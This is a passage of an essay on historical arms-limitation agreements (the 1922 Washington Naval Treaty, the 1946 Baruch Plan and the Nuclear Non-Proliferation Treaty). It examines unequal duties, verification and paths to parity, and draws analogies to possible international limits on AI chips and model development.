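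A route to parity sets out how weaker parties can one day have the same rights and duties as the leader. The GATT's principle of graduation was meant to do this. But the route may exist only on paper if the leader decides when a follower has become "responsible" enough, because it can move the standard each time the follower gets close. Timing also matters. The Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan of 1946 partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage. Parity can also come from the leader giving up the dangerous technology, so a limit that offers others no path to building frontier models may still be fair if the leader gives them up too.

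The last question is who can change the limit, grant exceptions or decide that a state has broken it. A state that wrote the limit and controls these decisions can make a fair rule unfair after the others have signed. Formal votes can hide such control. A council with one vote per country would still depend on the leading AI state if that state supplied its budget, technical staff and most of its information about AI. The state that wrote the limit may also have an honest reason to keep a veto, because a majority that doesn't share its fear of a catastrophe could vote to relax the limit.

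## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited five navies roughly in proportion to their strength, similar to a treaty that froze each country's share of AI chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy each accepted a ceiling on capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships of the time) and agreed, with a few exceptions, to stop building them for ten years. The limits held until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and historians disagree about whether the unequal ceilings were to blame.

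### The 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the three largest naval powers were on the verge of a new arms race. The United States was building a fleet at least as strong as Britain's, and Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers to hold off the Americans. The British government had reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete with both, as the historian John Maurer recounts in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). When the conference opened in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building immediately and scrap ships, including many unfinished American ones.

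The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these numbers:

| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
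| France | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The ceilings for capital ships applied once new ships had replaced the old ones, so Britain, France and Italy could start above theirs. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan had to disable nearly all the capital ships they could not keep, including those still under construction, within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) puts the loss at seventy dreadnoughts, the modern battleships of the day. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) gives a rough total of over 1.6 million tons for all five powers.

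The ratio didn't measure what each country needed. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, called it "a practical principle of easy application". Britain and the United States had the same ceiling, but Britain had to protect an empire on every ocean, while the United States could concentrate on Japan. Hall therefore concludes that equal fleets made the United States strategically superior.

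Basing the limits on existing strength also gave countries a reason to finish ships quickly. Japan rushed to complete the battleship *Mutsu* and then insisted on keeping it. The United States and Britain agreed, but in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A treaty that froze shares of AI chips could similarly reward whoever installed the most before the count.

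Hughes's offer bound the United States as well as its rivals, but how much the Americans gave up is less clear. Maurer argues that their building programme would have given them the stronger battle fleet by the mid-1920s. He disputes Bruce Berkowitz's suggestion in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have ruled out heavy spending anyway. Maurer replies that Britain was prepared to build, and that attempts to reach an agreement in 1919 had failed. President Warren Harding wanted a proposal generous enough that Congress would pay for more ships if other countries refused it. The offer was therefore a real concession, but Harding planned to threaten a naval race if talking sweetly didn't work.

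### Why Japan accepted less than parity

The Japanese navy was worried about relative gains and wanted 70% of American strength, not 60%. Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's book, explains that the navy's planners had obtained a copy of an American war plan. From this and other intelligence, they concluded that the US Navy needed a superiority of at least three to two to cross the Pacific and cut off Japan's trade. If Japan had 70% of American tonnage, the Americans would have 1.43 tons for every Japanese ton, slightly less than they needed. At 60% they would have 1.67, which was enough.

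Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60% anyway. Cost was a major reason. Japan was in a postwar recession, and in 1919 he had told a parliamentary committee that the country was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. He also thought the essence of national defence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. The Japanese archive centre JACAR gives similar reasons in *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*.

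In return, Kato obtained a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. It covered the American islands of Guam and the Philippines, British Hong Kong, and Japan's outlying islands, but not Hawaii or Singapore. The ban made the American advantage in ships much harder to use, because a fleet needs somewhere nearby to refuel and make repairs. By Hall's account, the nearest American base was at Pearl Harbor, 4,000 miles from Japan. He and Maurer both conclude that the treaty left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, despite its smaller fleet.

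The Americans also knew how far Japan was willing to retreat. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, as he later revealed in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). In a telegram from late November, Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and to fall back to 65% if necessary. If that failed, they could accept 60% with a guarantee about Pacific bases. Hughes could therefore refuse to go above 60% with little fear of losing the agreement. But Asada writes that, as soon as Kato heard the proposal, he decided Japan would have to accept it. The intercepts may have mattered mainly because they saved the Americans from offering an unnecessary concession.

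Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation to its leader, opposed the deal. He argued that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to parity and that 70% was already a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60%, he shouted in tears that war with America had begun.

### How the race moved to cruisers

The treaty capped total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. Other warships were limited to 10,000 tons each, and new ones to 8-inch guns, but countries could build as many as they liked. They soon built large cruisers close to both limits. Hall writes that the treaty almost entirely determined the design of these "Washington cruisers", because naval architects wanted the most powerful ship that would not count as a capital ship.

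France had demanded a battle fleet as large as Japan's, but gave way because it could not afford to build one. It then refused any limit on the number of cruisers and submarines. Both France and Japan built these ships partly to make up for their smaller battle fleets, and they could do so without cheating because the treaty did not limit the number. A cap on the operations used to train AI models could similarly encourage developers to find methods that get more out of each operation.

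The ceilings also allowed aircraft carriers, then an experimental type of ship, and a country could convert up to two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. Japan converted the battle cruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The limit still had value despite the substitutes. Maurer points out that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than a battleship race would have been. The powers also gave up new battleships and kept older ones, although states usually prefer the opposite. This complicates the later claim that great powers limit only weapons for which they have substitutes.

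There was also some cheating. Navies could count one another's battleships, which were hard to hide and slow to build, but a ship's weight was harder to judge. The treaty required each country to report the tonnage of its new capital ships and carriers but did not provide for inspectors. Japan declared its *Nachi*- and *Atago*-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but Hall cites reports that they displaced about 3,000 tons more.

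### The repair attempted in London

The United States and Britain tried and failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927. Britain had conceded parity in battleships but wanted more cruisers than the Americans to protect its empire. By 1929, according to Hall, the two countries were on the brink of a cruiser race.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. It also prolonged the break in battleship building. In the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers agreed not to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Hall credits the treaty with preventing an increase in American and British cruisers, destroyers and submarines for about four years. But France and Italy stayed outside the new tonnage limits because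 France would not accept equality with Italy. This was also a problem for Britain, which had to plan against the French and Italian fleets as well as Japan's.

Japan again had to accept 60% of the American level in heavy cruisers, but its total for all the smaller classes was about 70%, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. It also got parity in submarines. Japan already had more than 60% of American or British numbers in several classes, so applying the Washington ratio to all of them would have forced Japan to cut its fleet without requiring cuts from the others.

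These better terms did not satisfy the treaty's opponents. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval general staff, tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty. The navy later claimed that signing it had violated the emperor's authority over the armed forces. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overrode the general staff's objections, but the dispute became a constitutional crisis. Kato Tomosaburo, who had restrained the opponents in Washington, had died in 1923.

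In 1934 the Japanese navy demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Under the treaty's terms, notice from any one member ended the treaty for all of them, so it expired on 31 December 1936.

### Did the ratio doom the treaty?

Hall calls the 5:3 ratio between the Western powers and Japan "a disastrous mistake". He argues that it offended Japan and isolated the pro-Western leaders who had accepted it, and that Britain and the United States still could not match Japan in the western Pacific because of the ban on bases.

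Asada's research supports the first part of this argument. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) describes strong and growing opposition inside the Japanese navy during the seemingly calm 1920s. His chapter in Goldstein and Maurer traces its effect on policy. In 1923 Kato Kanji and his allies obtained a new national defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy, and predicted a clash sooner or later.

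But some of the anger came from the size of the cuts, not from their inequality. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth as large as the previous one. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination of Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932 came from classes that were affected. If the United States and Britain had also accepted a limit of 315,000 tons, the treaty would have been equal, but the Japanese navy would still have faced the same cuts.

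Maurer puts more weight on what changed in the 1930s. He argues that the treaty prevented a dangerous battleship race and postponed a new generation of giant battleships for fifteen years, but broke down after the Depression and the conflict with China had radicalised Japanese politics. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that the Japanese navy was doing its job when it opposed limits it thought endangered the country, but that long-standing defects in civil-military relations allowed it to impose its view on the government.

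The timing favours this second reading. Japan accepted the 5:3 ratio from 1922 until 1934, so the ratio alone cannot explain why Japan left when it did. It may still have made leaving more likely, because moderate politicians had to defend an inequality that anyone could understand. The ban on Pacific bases was a valuable concession to Japan but much harder to explain to the public. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaign, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Manchurian Incident of 1931, which began Japan's conquest of Manchuria. From 1933 the navy tried to regain control by speaking to the public directly.

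A slightly better ratio would probably not have saved the treaty. In 1930 Japan got about 70% across the smaller classes, close to what the navy had demanded in 1921, but the opposition still grew stronger. Parity might have satisfied Kato Kanji, but the United States had little reason to offer it in 1921 when it could outbuild Japan. Kato Tomosaburo expected Japan to lose a shipbuilding race, in which case 5:3 was better than no treaty. This assumes Congress would have paid for the American ships, which was uncertain.

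The treaty had no agreed way to raise Japan's share. Any member could call a conference if it thought its security needs had changed, but amendments needed everyone's consent. Japan could therefore reach parity only if its rivals agreed or if it left the treaty. A limit that froze each country's share of AI chips would give a fast-growing country the same two options, unless it included a rule for adjusting the shares.

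Once Japan had turned against the limits, they burdened the countries that still wanted them. Hall argues that after 1931 they restrained Britain and the United States more than Japan. Maurer faults the British and American governments for trying to preserve the system in the 1930s, when they could have used its collapse to win public support for rearmament.

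## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every country placed its dangerous atomic work under an international authority. Unlike the Washington treaty, which had let the strongest navies stay strongest, the Baruch Plan would eventually have left every country without bombs. But the United States would have kept its own until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

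Scientists had been proposing international control since before the first bomb exploded. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. That year Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month.

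### Why inspection would not be enough

The US State Department asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. Because they reported to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, people call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants first considered the obvious idea, a ban enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

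The consultants' main reason was that a country making atomic fuel for power stations takes many of the same steps as a country making bombs. It could promise not to divert the material, but its neighbours could rely only on its word, and the fear that a rival was cheating would be a reason to cheat. Monitoring a single uranium enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such an "immense and dreary task".

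They proposed instead that no country should do the dangerous work at all. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that it was useless for weapons. (Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible.)

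An international monopoly would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under an ordinary ban, inspectors would have to find out what each nuclear plant was for. If only the Authority could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager want governments to reconsider a monopoly for AI, partly because it would need less invasive monitoring. The atomic monopoly had the advantage that nobody could make bombs on a large scale without uranium, so the Authority would know which material to control.

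A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among several countries. If one country seized its plants, the others would be warned and could take over the plants on their own territory and rearm too.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made several changes to their plan, such as leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry. The changes that mattered most to the Soviet Union concerned punishment and the American bombs.

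In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time to debate what to do. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a penalty, and Baruch insisted that no country that broke the agreement should be able to protect itself with a veto.

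Several Americans thought Baruch's position on the veto was a mistake, including Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed, so the veto would make little difference. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise.

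His other change concerned timing. The consultants had not fixed a date for the United States to stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee had said only that this would have to happen at some stage. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop production and dispose of its bombs only once an adequate system of control was in effective operation, with punishments in place.

Much of the American advantage during the transition was already in the consultants' report, though critics sometimes blame Baruch for all of it. One of the consultants' criteria was that, if the plan collapsed, a country such as the United States should still be secure compared with any other.

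### The Soviet reply and the Atomic Energy Act

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two UN committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to oversee compliance, would work under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

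Baruch's American critics had not addressed one reason the veto mattered to the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be American. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only from decisions about punishment, but a Soviet government that expected hostile inspectors would also expect them to accuse it unfairly, and without the veto it could not block the punishment.

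Skobeltsyn also saw that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces what happened next through Stalin's papers. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn urged his superiors to take a more active line. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent control of atomic energy with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. The inspectors would still have worked within the Security Council system, so the change did not settle the argument over the veto.

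When the Commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the report containing Baruch's proposals, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention effectively ended the plan, although talks continued into 1948.

Meanwhile the United States had tightened its own secrecy. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act barred sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain, which had paused its own bomb project to join the American one and believed that Roosevelt had promised to keep cooperating after the war. Britain then built a bomb by itself and tested it in October 1952.

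The Act did not legally contradict Baruch's offer, because it allowed a later international agreement to override it. Like his plan, it required safeguards before sharing. But it made the US Congress the judge of whether the safeguards were good enough. And a Soviet diplomat could reasonably ask why the United States would share its knowledge with a rival when it would not share it with the ally that had helped produce it.

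### What each side would risk during the transition

The Soviet Union had accepted the idea of stages, and the dispute was over which country would be exposed first. The resolution that created the Commission called for separate stages that would each build confidence for the next, and it followed from a proposal Molotov had made with his American and British counterparts.

Acheson's committee and the consultants described the order in which the Authority would take over activities and the United States would reveal what it knew. With Baruch's condition on the bombs added, the transition would have looked roughly like this:

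| Stage | What the United States would still hold | What the United States would reveal | What the Soviet Union would reveal or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Bombs, plants, weapons laboratory and raw materials | Enough theory for others to judge the plan | Nothing |
| Authority takes control of raw materials | Bombs, plants and weapons laboratory | Most of the remaining science, and its knowledge of ores | The location and control of its uranium and thorium |
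| Authority takes over production | Bombs and weapons laboratory | How to build and run the plants | Any plants of its own that could make bomb material |
| Authority takes over weapons research, and the system is fully working | No bombs, but long experience of making them | How to build a bomb | Any weapons work of its own |

The real timetable, including when a country had to close its own plants, would have depended on negotiation. Even the early disclosures in the first row carried some risk for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that they could save up to a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb within five years.

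Raw materials came first because the Authority could not rule out secret production without knowing where the uranium was. The rule applied to every country, so American deposits would also have come under the Authority. But the United States would still have had its bombs after the survey, while the Soviet Union would have lost one of its few advantages. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and was asked to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

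For this reason, Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan as containing a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could walk away after the survey having lost little. Baruch said he would accept stages fixed in the Authority's charter, or some agreed way of moving from one to the next. But he did not say who would decide that the controls were "adequate", so it is unclear whether the plan met the last of the five signs of a protective limit, that someone other than the limit's author controls the decisions.

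The United States could also have used the survey's map of Soviet mines and plants to choose targets for an attack. Some influential Americans, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force before the Soviet Union got the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its atomic facilities. Truman never adopted such a policy, but Soviet leaders could not be sure that he or a later president wouldn't.

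*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that, if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would always be in a favourable position because the existing plants were on its territory. This assurance probably made the plan easier to defend in Washington, but the State Department published the report, so the Soviet government could read it too.

The sequence Gromyko proposed would have shifted the danger to the United States. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs within three months and trust that no Soviet laboratory was secretly building one. They were also withdrawing troops from Europe while a large Soviet army remained there. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, cites this as a reason they would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

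A simple example shows how much trust Baruch's order of steps required. Suppose the Soviet Union valued a completed plan at 3, having its own bomb at 2, and an American walkout after the survey at 0. If s is the probability that the United States would see the plan through, joining is worth 3s, so the Soviet Union should join only if s is above two thirds. If the survey would also help American bombers, a walkout might be worth −4. Joining would then be worth 3s − 4(1 − s), or 7s − 4. In that case s would have to be above six sevenths, about 86%, which is more trust than most governments would have placed in a rival in 1946.

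Smaller steps might have reduced the danger. For example, the United States could have given up a few bombs for each Soviet region that the Authority surveyed. But it had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, and trading them a few at a time would have revealed how small the stockpile was, which it did not want the Soviet Union to know. The exchange would also have been hard to undo. If it broke down, the United States could build more bombs and would still know where the Soviet uranium was.

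Deciding who acts first would be difficult for AI too. A developer could delete its best model in front of inspectors and still have another copy, but rivals that had opened their data centres in return could not take back what the inspectors had learned.

### Why the plan failed

Some evidence suggests that the United States never expected the plan to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians now think Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control. He and his advisers preferred no deal to one that required substantial American compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. By mid-1946 Truman's administration had largely given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Shane Maddock,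 in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), takes the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy.

The consultants, however, seem to have believed their plan could work, and it would have ended the American monopoly if both sides had carried it out. The plan therefore began as a sincere proposal, but people who cared less whether it succeeded then took it over. Their doubts about Soviet intentions also don't explain why Stalin refused. If he thought Baruch was bluffing, he could have accepted the plan in principle and bargained over the stages, giving up little until the survey began.

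The order of the stages is a better explanation for the Soviet objections. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a more flexible plan that allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But Truman was upset when Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow, and Byrnes had to put them back. The administration was therefore unlikely to offer a more generous order, and nobody can know whether a more trusting Soviet government would have accepted one.

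Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. In the example, if he valued his own bomb at more than 3, no promise to complete the plan would have persuaded him. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. This doesn't settle the question, because a government can build a weapon as insurance while it negotiates, and the United States was also still making bombs. But Stalin also opposed letting in foreign inspectors, which any serious agreement would have required.

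Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection from someone who had defended the Soviet position himself. It also leaves some room for the other explanations, because Stalin's refusal may have depended partly on what he expected from Truman. But Gromyko's account fits what Holloway found in the cables, where Stalin and Molotov took great care over how the Soviet position looked but gave little sign of wanting an agreement.

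Stalin's determination to build the bomb is therefore the best-supported explanation for the failure in 1946. The order of the plan's stages would probably have put off even a more cooperative leader. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly conclude that the plan had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own, and that better diplomacy alone would not have saved it. They suggest it might have worked in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the Soviet Union had equalled the United States in both nuclear and conventional forces.

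The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, much closer to Bush and Conant's estimate than to Groves's. It ended the American monopoly, but the United States already had more than 100 bombs, and it responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

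## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain, France and China had tested atomic bombs by the end of 1964, and many governments expected more countries to follow. The Baruch Plan would have left no country with a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep their bombs and barred its other members from acquiring them. These duties are openly unequal, yet 191 states, nearly every country in the world, belong to the treaty.

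### Two sets of duties

Article IX sorts the members by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built a bomb. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), gives the two groups these duties:

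| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | No ban on having bombs, but they may not hand them over or help others get them | May not make, receive or control bombs |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspections of all peaceful nuclear activities |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear technology | Same right |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Same duty |
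| VIII | Each can veto an amendment | Only those on the inspection agency's board can veto an amendment |

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little under Article I, because by 1968 neither wanted another country to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries that could have built a bomb gave up much more under Article II.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, check that members without bombs don't divert nuclear material from power stations or laboratories to weapons. Article III also bars every member from selling nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without bombs unless the material comes under the same inspections.

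Article IV compensates the members that give up the bomb. All members have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology must help the others develop it. A member can therefore legally build an enrichment plant for reactor fuel, under inspection, and then leave the treaty and use the plant for bombs. The American consultants of 1946 rejected a ban with inspections because of this difficulty. Article X lets a member leave with only three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests.

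The treaty's only path to equality is disarmament under Article VI. The article obliges all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and nobody inspects the result. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but it could not force them to. Members cannot easily achieve equality by changing the cut-off date instead, because any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment.

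The members without bombs once had some leverage over the five nuclear-armed members. Article X gave the treaty an initial life of twenty-five years, after which a majority could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. A fixed period would have let the members without bombs threaten to end the treaty if the five did not disarm. Carrying out this threat would have been risky, because ending the treaty would also have released their neighbours from the promise not to build bombs. On 11 May 1995, after strong American lobbying, the members extended the treaty indefinitely and received a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process in return.

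### How two rivals wrote a common treaty

Ireland proposed a treaty at the UN in 1961, and a committee of eighteen countries was supposed to negotiate it in Geneva. Brazil, Egypt, India, Mexico and Nigeria all suggested provisions. But the American and Soviet delegations drafted the text in private and regularly rejected proposals from countries outside their alliances, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, an assessment of the treaty's first fifty years. A Brazilian diplomat who took part later said that, in his view, "there were no negotiations" in the committee.

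The hardest bargaining was over West Germany. The United States had been planning a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed NATO fleet that several allies would run together. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the Soviet government feared any step that would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two superpowers worked out an agreement on nuclear sharing within NATO. The United States gave up the fleet but kept its own bombs on allied territory.

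The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). The IAEA lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as the four opponents, and India, Brazil, Argentina and France among those abstaining. France and China were both among the five states the treaty privileged, but neither joined until 1992.

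### Why the others signed

For many countries, the most likely enemy is a neighbour that also has no nuclear weapons. The treaty treats two such neighbours equally, because each agrees not to build them and can expect inspectors to watch the other. A government that would build nuclear weapons only if its neighbour did therefore has a good reason to join, even if it resents the privileges the treaty gives the five recognised nuclear powers.

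This reason depends on the neighbour keeping its promise. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the non-proliferation regime to test whether an institution's track record affects how well states comply later, and found strong evidence that it does. This fits Keohane's view that the most useful thing a regime provides is information about what others are doing.

The treaty did not offer that equality to a country with a nuclear neighbour. Japan faced China, which had tested a bomb in 1964 and was still outside the treaty when Japan signed in 1970. Conservative politicians delayed ratification until 1976 because they wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. President Gerald Ford's administration helped overcome their opposition by reaffirming that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack.

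Indonesia joined the treaty to get nuclear technology. It showed little interest for most of the 1970s, until it wanted nuclear power reactors. By then the United States and other suppliers had made it hard for countries outside the treaty to import nuclear equipment. The minister for research told parliament in 1978 that ratifying would open the way to talks on foreign aid and nuclear cooperation. The suppliers' restrictions were a mild case of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

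Some governments joined under direct pressure. South Korea ratified in April 1975, after the United States threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988, after its purchase of Chinese missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads alarmed Washington. The Soviet Union pushed Egypt to sign in 1968 and North Korea to join in 1985.

*Durable institution under fire?* concludes that the treaty would probably not have come close to universal membership without persistent American pressure. That seems right for the last reluctant states, but it doesn't explain why dozens of countries joined without being threatened. A single country's motives for joining are also hard to separate. South Korea had an American security guarantee, American nuclear contracts and a hostile neighbour, and the American threat worked because the country had come to rely on the guarantee and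 the contracts.

### Superpower collusion

Some scholars have described the treaty as a grand bargain that left all its members better off, while others have seen it as a cartel of nuclear powers keeping everyone else out. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other.

Suppose thirty countries could build a bomb. Twenty-five would rather not have one if their neighbours don't, and five want one whatever anyone else does. Stopping a determined country takes one unit of resources, in aid, guarantees or sanctions, and the superpowers would together commit up to ten units to keep bombs from spreading. That is enough to stop five countries but not thirty, so the cartel can work only if the grand bargain keeps the other twenty-five from wanting bombs. The cartel in turn protects the bargain, because if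 the five built bombs, their neighbours would want them too.

The superpowers also had to cooperate with each other. If the United States threatened to cut off aid to an ally that wanted a bomb, and the Soviet Union offered to replace the aid, the United States might lose the ally without stopping the bomb. In 1976 inspectors found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium declarations, and the American ambassador threatened to end nuclear, military and economic assistance. Taiwan stopped the disputed activities. The Soviet Union had not offered Taiwan or South Korea an alternative.

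Coe and Vaynman argue that the two Cold War rivals helped each other in this way because both had learned how difficult a nuclear-armed ally could be. France had loosened its ties to NATO, and China had broken with the Soviet Union. They tested this theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and the reactions matched their predictions. They also conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

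The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees with their account of the origins. In his review for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he argues that the Soviet Union always worried most about Germany, and that the superpowers changed course because each could now destroy the other. CNA's account of the negotiations supports him on Germany. But his objection is about why the superpowers cooperated, so it does little to weaken the argument about enforcement.

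That argument should worry anyone who hopes to copy the treaty. It implies that near-universal consent was not enough to sustain unequal duties, which held because two rivals policed them together. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks what would happen if the United States became unwilling to enforce the rules or China did not want to help. There are already signs of this. Russia and China have agreed to supply nuclear technology to countries that refuse the stricter inspections the United States favours. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) also argues that American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are becoming less effective.

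### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India campaigned for nuclear restraint until the mid-1960s. In October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, China tested a nuclear weapon. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes how the test forced India to debate openly for the first time whether to build a bomb. The treaty later recognized as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested before 1 January 1967. China qualified, but India could join only by giving up the option of matching it, and refused to sign.

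In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using material and technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for civilian purposes. India had not broken the treaty, because it had not joined it, but the test showed that a poor country could turn civilian help into a bomb.

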